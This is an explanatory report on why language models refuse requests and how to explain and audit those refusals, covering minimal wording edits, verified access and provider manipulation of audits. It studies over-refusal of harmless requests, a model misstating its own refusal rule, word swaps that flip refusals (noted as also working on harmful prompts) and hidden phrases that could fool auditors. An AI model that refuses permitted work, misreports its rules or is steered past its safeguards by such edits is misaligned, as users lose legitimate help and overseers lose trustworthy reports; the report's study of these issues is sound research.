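| Honest users refused for each ill-meaning user refused | about 4,200 | about 10,000 |

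Publishing the explanation helps about 300,000 honest users, but the remaining refusals are no better targeted than refusing one user in ten at random. The developer might as well ignore whether a user mentions a licence, and either answer everyone or look for better evidence. If the developer refuses everyone instead, the honest users who mentioned a licence from the start lose the answers they used to get.

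For rat poison, answering everyone makes sense because the instructions are already on the packet. Losing the cue matters much more when an answer could enable serious harm. The loss may also be smaller than in this example. If only 30% of ill-meaning users adopted the sentence, it would still be evidence of good intent, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. A developer could estimate the actual percentage by checking how often the sentence appears, before and after publication, in requests from accounts later banned for misuse.

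### Rules that reward real change

Miller and colleagues show why it is difficult to design a rule that people can satisfy only by improving. In their example, a company favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. The rule rewards improvement only if contributing makes people better programmers, but the company's records could look the same if good programmers tended to contribute more.

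They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

and say that the rule rewards improvement if I(f) is positive. They then prove that anyone with a general method for designing such rules could use it to work out which features cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes from data, which is often very hard.

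A rule based only on an indicator can still reward improvement if the easiest way to change the indicator involves changing the cause. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, for example, but an exam rewards studying if cheating is harder. With prompts, typing a sentence is always the easiest option, so a rule about wording never gives anyone a reason to get a licence, though a rule that checked the licence itself might.

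Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, take the opposite starting point and ask which explanations a bank should give if people will act on them. The bank can use at most k different explanations across all its applicants, and applicants follow the one they receive if the benefit at least equals the effort. Among the explanations that an applicant would follow, the bank gives the one that most raises the chance of repayment, which may not be the easiest. The bank's aim is to maximise the average of

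π(x) × (P(y = 1 | x) − γ)

after everyone has responded. Here π(x) is the probability of approving someone with data x, P(y = 1 | x) is their chance of repaying, and γ reflects the cost of lending. No efficient method is known for finding the best set of explanations. But a simple procedure that repeatedly adds the most useful remaining explanation achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. In their experiments on lending and credit card data, openness increased the bank's profit, so lenders may have less reason for secrecy than they think.

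That conclusion depends on Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's stated assumption that people who change their data become as likely to repay as others with the same data. This is plausible for someone who pays off a credit card, but rewording a prompt doesn't make a user less likely to misuse the answer. The approach could still help a developer choose what to suggest after a refusal. Instead of offering the smallest edit that works, the model could suggest a related question whose answer is useful and hard to abuse, such as which baits are safe near stored food.

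### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that helps each person who follows it can still make decisions worse overall. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for accurate classifiers. When a bank's model is accurate, an applicant on its decision boundary is as likely to default as to repay. Minimal advice moves rejected applicants, who would probably have defaulted, to that boundary, where the bank approves them. Rejections that were mostly right are replaced by approvals that are wrong half the time.

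In the paper's main example, half the population would repay and half would default, and the best possible model is wrong about 12% of the time (rounded to 0.1 in the paper). If everyone the model rejects moves to the boundary and becomes as likely to repay as the people already there, the model is wrong about half of them. Because they make up half the population, they contribute 25 percentage points to the overall error rate. Errors among those already approved contribute another 6, for a total of 31%. If people change only their data and not their chance of repaying, the bank approves everyone and is wrong 50% of the time.

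In most experiments on real data, error rates rose when people followed recourse advice. On US census data, for instance, a simple linear model's error rate rose from 21% to 30% when people followed advice from Wachter and colleagues' method. Error rates fell in some cases, including from 15% to 5% for one model. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that recourse can reduce errors when a model does little better than guessing on the people it rejects.

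According to a theorem on algorithmic recourse, when people change only their data and not the facts it describes, errors increase only if more than half of the rejected people who use the advice deserved rejection. Over-refusal falls below that threshold because most of the refused requests are harmless. For example, nearly everyone refused for asking about rat poison has a harmless request, so telling them to write "bait" instead would reduce errors even though only the wording changes.

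The theorem counts all errors equally, however, and answering a harmful request may be far worse than refusing a harmless one. If a harmful answer is w times as bad as a needless refusal, sharing the edit is worthwhile only if more than w harmless users benefit for every harmful one. With one ill-meaning user in 10,000, sharing "bait" is worthwhile unless a harmful answer about rat poison is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. For a request about a dangerous pathogen, w could be much larger.

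Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't suitable for broad use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This goes too far, because they measure only how accurate decisions are. If an applicant raises her chance of repaying from 10% to 50%, their measure records only that the bank is now more likely to make a mistake about her, although she is better off financially. They also find that a bank expecting people to use recourse has an incentive to raise its threshold until it approves the same people as before. If applicants have changed only their data, the only result is wasted effort, as with the unread books. If they have really become more likely to repay, the bank ends up with safer borrowers.

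Retraining can add to these effects. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of recourse. In each round, 5% of the people still in the rejected group followed the advice they were given, and the researchers then retrained the model. The decision boundary tended to move towards the rejected group, so a bank, for example, would lend to more people who were less likely to repay. On data about credit card defaults, the F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the worst cases on one artificial dataset, the final models classified nearly a quarter of people differently from the original models.

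The simulations probably exaggerate the danger, because Altmeyer and colleagues counted everyone who followed the advice as creditworthy when they retrained the model. A real bank would eventually notice when borrowers defaulted. On artificial data, the researchers reduced the shifts by advising people to go well past the decision boundary, but the benefit was less clear on real data.

If the bank does notice the defaults, the advice can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* tested this by retraining models on data that included people who had followed the advice. In a college admissions example, the acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not change when the advice aimed at real improvement. The researchers deliberately made mere indicators easier to change, so the size of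 the fall is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Even advice to improve can fail in this way. The same study describes an employer that accepts applicants with a degree and an active GitHub profile, 55% of whom are qualified. Rejected applicants have neither, and they tend to be less able to work independently, which the employer cannot observe. When they follow the advice and get a degree, they end up with active profiles too, but only 18% of them are qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, only 43% of all applicants with a degree and an active profile are qualified. The retrained model rejects every such applicant, including those who never needed advice.

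Something similar could happen with refusals. If "bait" became a popular way to disguise harmful requests, a developer might add examples containing the word to the refusal training. Models can learn to refuse harmless wording that appears in such examples, so pest-control firms that had always written "bait" might start getting refusals.

### Whether to give users precise reasons

Because of these risks, people disagree about how much a refusal should explain. Those who favour usable reasons can argue that recourse helps people plan their lives, and that users can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. Hardt and colleagues also argue against secrecy on practical grounds, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work the rule out from the decisions. This is especially easy with a chat model. Withholding reasons can therefore hurt honest users more than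 the people it should stop, since an ordinary warehouse manager may give up after one refusal, while somebody determined to get a harmful answer will keep trying.

However, many ill-meaning users may be curious or impulsive rather than determined, and a little inconvenience may stop them. An edit found by trial and error helps only the person who finds it until they share it, while a precise reason in every refusal would reach everyone. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez limit the number of explanations partly to stop people from reconstructing the whole rule. Hardt and colleagues accept that a rule may sometimes need to be secret to work well.

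Each side is right about some requests. Giving precise reasons for a refusal does little damage if nearly all the users who are refused are harmless, if the possible harm is small, or if users could easily discover the reasons anyway. All three conditions hold for questions about rat poison, but it's possible that none does for requests for help with a biological weapon. The same explanation can apply to both kinds of request, however. The word swaps that Zhang and colleagues tested also worked on harmful prompts, so a public list of words that trigger refusals could help people with dangerous requests. When a harmless word causes refusals, it is usually better to tell the developer, who can correct the model so that nobody needs the workaround.

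### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company publishes its document, the Model Spec, because people need a clear public framework for AI behaviour. The version of 27 October 2025 states that models should follow instructions except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). In a safe completion, the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of declining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company adopted this style in the Model Spec in September 2025, expecting it to make replies more helpful and more transparent about safety limits. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values,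 including harm minimisation as well as honesty and transparency.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a direct part in training the company's models, though Anthropic acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match it. Under its guidance on declining a request, Claude may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent, but it should be open about not helping. It should not secretly give a worse answer while implying that it has done its best. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes this guidance in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and thinks that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

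This is a reasonable compromise, because a user who knows that an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere. But it doesn't fully hide the reason for a refusal, because someone can search for a minimal edit knowing only whether the model refused. Secretly giving worse answers would make that search harder, but it would also mislead every honest user who got one. A warehouse manager, for example, might follow incomplete instructions for handling poison, assuming they were safe.

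### Policies and safe alternatives

A refusal message can include the policy behind the refusal without the words that triggered it. This gives the warehouse manager grounds for an appeal, though not necessarily a wording that will be accepted. A user with bad intentions learns little from it, especially if the policy is already public.

The model can also offer a safe alternative. In terms of strategic classification, this reduces what people gain by gaming, whereas a stricter threshold increases the effort gaming takes. If every wording of a question leads to roughly the same safe answer, rewording it achieves little. In the warehouse case, the answer could explain how to use commercial bait according to the label and dispose of dead rats hygienically, which is probably all the manager wanted. But a safe alternative may be useless to a toxicologist who needs the missing details, and no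 honest rewording will help if those details are what the developer wants to withhold.

### Verified access

Developers can serve such users by checking who they are, because credentials are harder to fake than a typed claim. Suppose that 30% of honest users and 0.1% of ill-meaning users could pass a credential check. Honest users would then be 300 times as likely to pass, so passing would be strong evidence of honesty. Publishing the requirement might encourage more people of both kinds to apply, but it would not give anyone a licence or an employer they didn't already have. Passing the check would therefore lose much less of its value as evidence after publication than a sentence that anyone can type.

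OpenAI now runs several programmes of this kind. Its Daybreak programme is for people who defend computer systems, who often need to ask about the same weaknesses as attackers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, introduced on 7 August 2026 for approved defenders doing work that the system's owner has explicitly authorised. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities with general-purpose models. On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating vulnerabilities, reproducing them in an authorised test environment and checking that repairs work. OpenAI directs users to set up Daybreak before sending their first request.

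In biology, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Rosalind Research to a limited group of approved customers on 30 October. Releasebot reports that both the organisation and the individual user need approval, and that approval for Rosalind Discovery, a related product, is not enough. On business accounts, the model is off by default, and an administrator decides which approved researchers can use it. Programmes like this could help scientists whose legitimate work concerns toxins or pathogens, since rewording their requests would not solve their problem.

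Verification has its own social burden. Honest users have to apply, reveal who they are and wait for a decision, and people without an institution behind them may find it hardest to qualify. In the invented example, 70% of honest users could not pass. The check also identifies the account holder but not their intentions, so a developer still has to watch for misuse. This burden may be acceptable for a laboratory that will use a model every day, but a warehouse manager with one question about rats should get an answer without having to prove anything.

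## What an audit of refusals can infer

An auditor, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist, usually wants to know whether a model treats some topic or group of people differently, and why, not just how one user could have got an answer. Minimal edits support much weaker conclusions about such differences than people tend to draw.

### From an edit to a policy

Suppose an auditor finds that the warehouse manager gets an answer after replacing "poison" with "bait". It is tempting to argue as follows:

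1. Editing "poison" flipped the refusal.
2. So "poison" is why the model refused.
3. So the model has a policy about poison.

Establishing the flip takes repeated runs of both wordings, and fresh runs to confirm it if the edit came from a search.

Because of explanation multiplicity, the flip doesn't fully explain why the model refused. Replacing "bodies" or mentioning a licence also brings the refusal probability below 50%, so "poison" is at most part of the reason. The flip also doesn't establish whether "poison" caused the refusal or "bait", a typical pest-control word, prevented it. If the model answers just as often when the manager asks how to "poison the rats with bait", the presence of "bait" probably matters more.

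A "policy" can mean a regularity in the model's behaviour or a rule that its developer adopted. To show a regularity, an auditor needs to test many other prompts, such as questions about poisonous plants or detective novels, and retest later versions of the model, since an update can undo an edit's effect. Showing that the developer adopted a rule requires evidence of where the behaviour came from, such as the developer's guidelines, training data or system prompt. Xue and colleagues found that training on harmful requests can link harmless phrases like "create a video" to refusal, which can happen even if the developer has no rule against making videos.

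The edit shows that this version of the model, on this prompt, was sensitive to this wording. That is enough to refute a general claim, such as a developer's assurance that synonyms never affect refusals. It doesn't show how common such sensitivity is, partly because the auditor picked this request knowing that the model refused it.

### One explanation or many matched prompts

To make a claim about a topic, the auditor needs many matched prompts. For example, they could write 300 harmless questions in two versions each, one with "poison" and one with a synonym, and compare the refusal rates.

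The result would be an average, which may not reflect the effect for any one user. If "poison" raises the refusal probability by 40 percentage points in one question out of 20 and has no effect in the others, the average effect is two points. A developer might reasonably ignore an effect that small, but the average would not help the manager whose question is the exception. So a search is better for explaining a single refusal, and matched prompts are better for testing a general claim. A search can also suggest which words to test on new prompts, as when Goethals and colleagues took words from their explanations and tried them in new headlines.

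If the prompts are not matched, an auditor can find a gap in refusal rates between groups that the model treats alike. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 80% of hateful ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the test prompts about one group are hateful and 60% of the prompts about another are, the refusal rates are 20% and 50%. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating each group's refusal rate as if all groups had the same mix of harmless and toxic prompts. In their data, the correction changed rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model.

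### How many prompts an audit needs

Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. If the true refusal rates of two groups of prompts are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed in each group is then about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where the factor 7.85 reflects the two error rates. To tell a 10% refusal rate from 15%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per group. Smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect.

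| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

Matching reduces these numbers, because only the pairs with different outcomes affect the comparison. If the model refuses only the first version in a share b of the pairs and only the second in a share c, the number of pairs needed is about

7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

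With b = 7% and c = 2%, the gap is again five points, but 280 pairs are enough, for a total of 560 prompts instead of 1,360.

Running the same prompts more often is a poor substitute for writing more of them. If an auditor runs each prompt m times and the outcomes of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the replies are worth only as much as

(number of replies) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Most prompts draw nearly the same response every time, so ρ may be high. With ρ = 0.8, running 68 prompts ten times each gives 680 replies but only as much information as 83 separate prompts.

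Comparing many groups can also produce false positives. An audit of 15 groups allows 105 pairwise comparisons, and about five would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if the model treated every group alike.

### Personas and false refusals

One of the larger audits of this kind, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), varied the person mentioned in the prompt. It used 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability. The prompts asked 16 small and medium-sized open models to judge how polite a text was, how offensive it was, or whether one sentence followed from another. There were nine phrasings, some of which let the model answer freely while others demanded just a label. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so the audit used ten random combinations of persona and phrasing for each text, which still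 gave about 127,000 prompts per model.

The table shows how much refusal rates differed by task, model and persona.

| What varied | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task (average across models) | 1.4% (whether one sentence follows from another) | 14.7% (offensiveness) |
| Model (offensiveness task) | 0% (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 87.4% (Llama 2 13B) |
| Persona (average across models and tasks) | 4.2% (able-bodied person) | 14.7% (Black person) |

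Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. An auditor would have reported a serious problem after testing only Llama 2, but almost none after testing only Qwen 2.5.

The refusal rate for a White persona was 12.3%, so much of the gap between the Black and able-bodied personas seems to come from mentioning race at all rather than from bias against Black people. Some of the prompts also ask whether "a Black person" would classify something in a certain way. A model that refuses these may be declining to guess someone's opinion from their race, which is different from refusing to help a Black user. To test whether a model refuses Black users more often, an auditor would have to write prompts in which users mention their own race.

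The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" at the start of a reply, without checking the labels by hand. Any labeling errors probably matter little for the large differences between models, but they make small differences between personas less certain.

### Refusals to criticise governments

According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. The report covers a study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions.

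In March 2026, the Board sent ten models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each place had four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and the Board ran each prompt five times. An automatic classifier sorted the 13,524 replies into refusals and answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

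| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or argument in favour of violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for flyers and limericks showed a clear difference. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, mainly because the Board tested only ten places, no matter how many replies it collected about each.

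A rough check that counts each place once also supports the finding. Ranked by refusals, the restrictive places came first through fourth and sixth, and Taiwan came fifth. If the order were unrelated to the law, the restrictive places would rank at least this high in only two of 252 equally likely arrangements. But the Board deliberately picked well-known examples of restrictive places, so the result may not hold for other countries.

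The study shows how an audit can refute a model's stated policy without identifying the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and wrote all five criticising Trump. When it refused to write one about Turkey's president, it claimed that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". The results for Trump show that it did not apply that rule.

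Local law is a more plausible explanation, and some refusals cited it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the king. But local law does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, which does not punish such criticism, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model reacts to topics that are sensitive in China, or to anything it associates with political danger.

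The Oversight Board acknowledges that it cannot determine whether the cause is training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination. ABC News also describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots, so a model can reflect a government's restrictions even if no one planned it.

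The news report also went further than the study by describing the behaviour of chatbots. The Board tested the underlying models through cloud services, with the services' extra safety filters off and a system prompt that told the models to follow instructions exactly. It explicitly did not try to reproduce what people see in an app. The study's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick anywhere, but one table gives it a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The main result does not depend on that model, but the figures for individual models warrant caution.

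### How an audit can mislead itself

An auditor can also create the pattern they are looking for. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested four models on 400 ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or nonsensical prompts, under two system prompts, to measure how often they answer when they should ask for clarification or decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone appeared at first to produce a cascade of refusals on the ambiguous prompts.

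The cascade came from the test. Gupta had entered the prompts one after another in a single conversation, so the input for each new prompt included the earlier exchanges. In a revised analysis, Gupta ran each prompt in its own conversation, repeated the test three times, and found that the cascade was not a stable property of the model. The main finding, that models often answer when they shouldn't, still held.

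Testing prompts in the same conversation also makes a sample look larger than it is. By the formula for repeated runs, 100 prompts in one conversation whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent prompts. Adding more prompts to that conversation would hardly help, and even a precise result would describe how the model behaves late in a long conversation full of odd questions.

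The choice of labeller can matter as much. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label the same replies from 21 open models. The correlation between the two labellers' results was 0.99 for over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance rates. On one test set, one labeller found that Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 0.11% of toxic prompts, and the other found 1.12%. The labellers disagreed mostly about replies that combined some help with a warning. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident in a measured over-refusal rate but should check a harmful compliance rate with several labellers.

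### How a provider could mislead an auditor

These errors are accidental, but a provider may also want to hide something. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that looked fair from their counterfactuals but favoured one group.

Slack and colleagues' method exploits the way many searches work. The search starts from a person's data and makes small changes that seem to bring it closer to a good counterfactual. It stops when no small change helps, so it can end at a distant solution even when a nearer one exists. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that searches from people's real data would end at similarly distant solutions for both groups. But if someone first made a particular small change to the favoured group's data, the search would find a much nearer solution. In their loan example, adding half a year to a man's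 age led the search to much easier recourse.

They also trained a model to predict whether US communities had violent crime. A favourable prediction required changes of about the same size for mostly Black communities (35.7) and for others (35.3). After the small hidden change, the figure for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so checking accuracy would not have revealed this disparity. On German credit data, the reduction with the same search method was only 1.8-fold, probably because the data had fewer features.

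Starting the search from a randomly altered version of the data gave the best protection. When Slack and colleagues trained a model to beat this defence, the hidden advantage shrank to a factor of 1.2 and the model's accuracy dropped to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped.

They tested the trick only on tables of numbers, and it would not transfer directly to prompts. A search that tries every one-word edit cannot get stuck this way, though one that builds on its earlier edits, as CELL does, can. A provider could still train a model to answer more readily when a prompt contains a harmless phrase that only favoured customers' software adds. An auditor who never tried the phrase would conclude that the model treated everyone alike. Starting from several paraphrases of each request makes such a trick less likely to work but can't rule it out.

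It may be easier for a provider just to change some of the answers it gives the auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many changes this takes. If the true gap between two groups is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n prompts, the provider has to change at least

(d − ε) × n

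answers. With 400 prompts split equally between two groups, it can hide one percentage point by changing two answers. In an audit with 680 prompts per group, changing 21 answers would make a five-point gap look like a tolerable two.

Auditors can include control prompts to which they already know the model's normal answer. If the provider changes m of N answers and cannot recognise the k control prompts, the auditor catches at least one change with probability

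1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If 21 of 1,360 answers change, 50 control prompts have a 54% chance of detecting at least one of the changes. With language models, the control prompts should be ones the model almost always refuses or almost always answers, because otherwise an unexpected reply might be due to chance.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of prompts and using cryptography to keep it from knowing which answers the auditor reads. The provider would then have to change many more answers to hide the same gap, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. They developed the method for classifiers with two possible outputs, so an auditor would have to adapt it to written replies.

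This danger has already arisen in practice. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

Keeping the prompts secret therefore matters. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that a platform can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. The auditor accepts any set of answers that is both fair and plausible, and at least one such set must exist or no honest platform could pass. A platform that knows the auditor's standard for plausibility can find one of these sets and submit it. Public test sets such as XSTest are useful for research but poor for auditing a provider that has something to hide.

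### What different kinds of access would expose

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of testing from outside. It argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system and read its outputs, and that the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The results do so only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internals and documents about its development. The table applies these points to refusals.

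| Access | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The interface, through ordinary accounts | Answers that differ from those the provider gives a known auditor | Hidden phrases that nobody tries |
| Logs of real conversations | Whether users get the same treatment as the auditor, and whether a filter or the model refused | Requests that users never sent, or logs that the provider left out |
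| The model's weights | Sensitivity to hidden phrases, which an auditor can search for more efficiently using the model's internal calculations | Filters and system prompts, or a different model running on the public service |

An auditor's easiest protection is to use ordinary accounts, because a provider cannot easily alter its answers for an auditor it does not recognise. Examining logs is more intrusive because they contain users' private conversations. Access to the model's weights allows the most thorough tests, but the auditor still needs to confirm that the public service runs the same model. To determine whether the developer intended a pattern of refusals, the auditor would also need the developer's guidelines and training data.

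### What the law asks

Most laws that require an explanation of an automated decision apply to decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. They seldom cover a chatbot's refusal to answer a question.

US credit law requires a lender to give specific reasons for rejecting an applicant, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. By that standard, "this conflicts with my guidelines" would be an inadequate reason for a refusal. But the rule applies only to credit, so it covers a bank that uses a language model to reject loan applications but not the company behind a general chatbot.

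In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts this practice with the refusals the Oversight Board found. The proposed policy would probably not cover a model that openly declines to write a protest flyer, because that is not a distorted answer to a factual question.

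The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", though lawyers have long disputed how much explanation this requires. In a 2025 case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to an understandable account of how the decision used their data. It added that a counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A chatbot's refusal to answer a question about rats hardly has such a significant effect, but the law might apply if a public office used a chatbot to handle benefit claims and it refused to process one.

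Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions with significant effects that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The organisation must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then. Even after that date, it won't cover an ordinary refusal by a general chatbot.

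The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring reasons for a refusal. When a hosting service, such as a social network, removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must provide a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. A model that declines to write something has not removed anything the user posted, so the duty probably does not apply. It is unclear whether chatbot services count as hosts under the Act, but if one did, the duty might apply when it suspended an account because of the user's prompts. Even then, the service would have to cite the rule but would not have to identify the smallest change that would have avoided the suspension.

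### A standard for reporting refusals

The law rarely requires explanations of refusals, so auditors and providers would have to adopt any reporting standard voluntarily. The problems with inferring a policy from an edit suggest six things to report.

| What to report | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date, settings and means of access | Almost none | Providers can change filters or system prompts without changing the version |
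| Number of runs | About 500 to search 50 edits, plus 100–300 for each edit worth confirming | Many runs are wasteful when a model is consistent |
| All explanations found, with the edits that failed | A longer search, because it cannot stop at the first success | A full list can help people with harmful requests |
| A retest after each update | About 400 runs for a prompt and three edits | Developers release new versions too often |
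| Results on fresh prompts | Writing and checking several hundred matched pairs | Results from different years are harder to compare |
| Separate results for benign and harmful requests | A second set of prompts, and people to judge which are harmful | People disagree about what is harmful |

Auditors can partly answer the objection that models change without notice by recording when and how they accessed the model, so that others can see when the results might be out of date. They can also adjust the number of runs according to the results, since only close cases need extra runs.

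The objection to publishing every explanation is serious for dangerous requests, but an auditor can publish the number of explanations and send the wordings only to the developer. For harmless requests such as the warehouse manager's, a full list does little harm and stops the auditor from choosing the explanation that makes the best story. Listing the failed edits also lets readers judge how many chances the search had to succeed by luck.

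A small research group that can't afford to retest everything after each update could rerun a few dozen prompts near the decision boundary and repeat the full audit only if those results change. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the auditor can compare the new one only with results recorded earlier, which is another reason to save the prompts and replies.

Fresh prompts are worth the effort even when the provider is honest. Pu, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* that fixed test sets become less useful as models change and the prompts leak into training data, so they generate new prompts suited to each model. This makes it easier to find a model's weaknesses but harder to compare models, because each is tested on different prompts. An auditor could keep a small fixed set for comparisons, use private prompts for the main results,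 and publish those prompts afterwards so others can check the work.

Above all, auditors should report results for benign and harmful requests separately. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal was essentially uncorrelated with harmful compliance (−0.03). On one set of prompts, DeepSeek R1 7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless ones but complied harmfully with 29.7% of the toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%, while Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. A single refusal rate hides these differences, and *RefusalBench* found that it also ranks models misleadingly. Where people disagree about whether a request is harmful, auditors can report it in a third group.

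A report on the warehouse request could meet the standard in one paragraph. It would name the model version, the date and the programming interface, and state that the auditor ran each wording 300 times in separate conversations. It would give the refusal rates as 80% for the original request, 40% for the version with "bait", 45% for the version with "carcasses" and 30% for the version with the licence, and note that none of the other 47 edits brought the rate below 50%. It would also state that the word "poison" raised the refusal rate from 10% to 15% on 280 new pairs of harmless pest-control questions, and that the model refused all 300 requests for help with poisoning a person. Finally, it would include the auditor's plan to repeat the tests on the next version.
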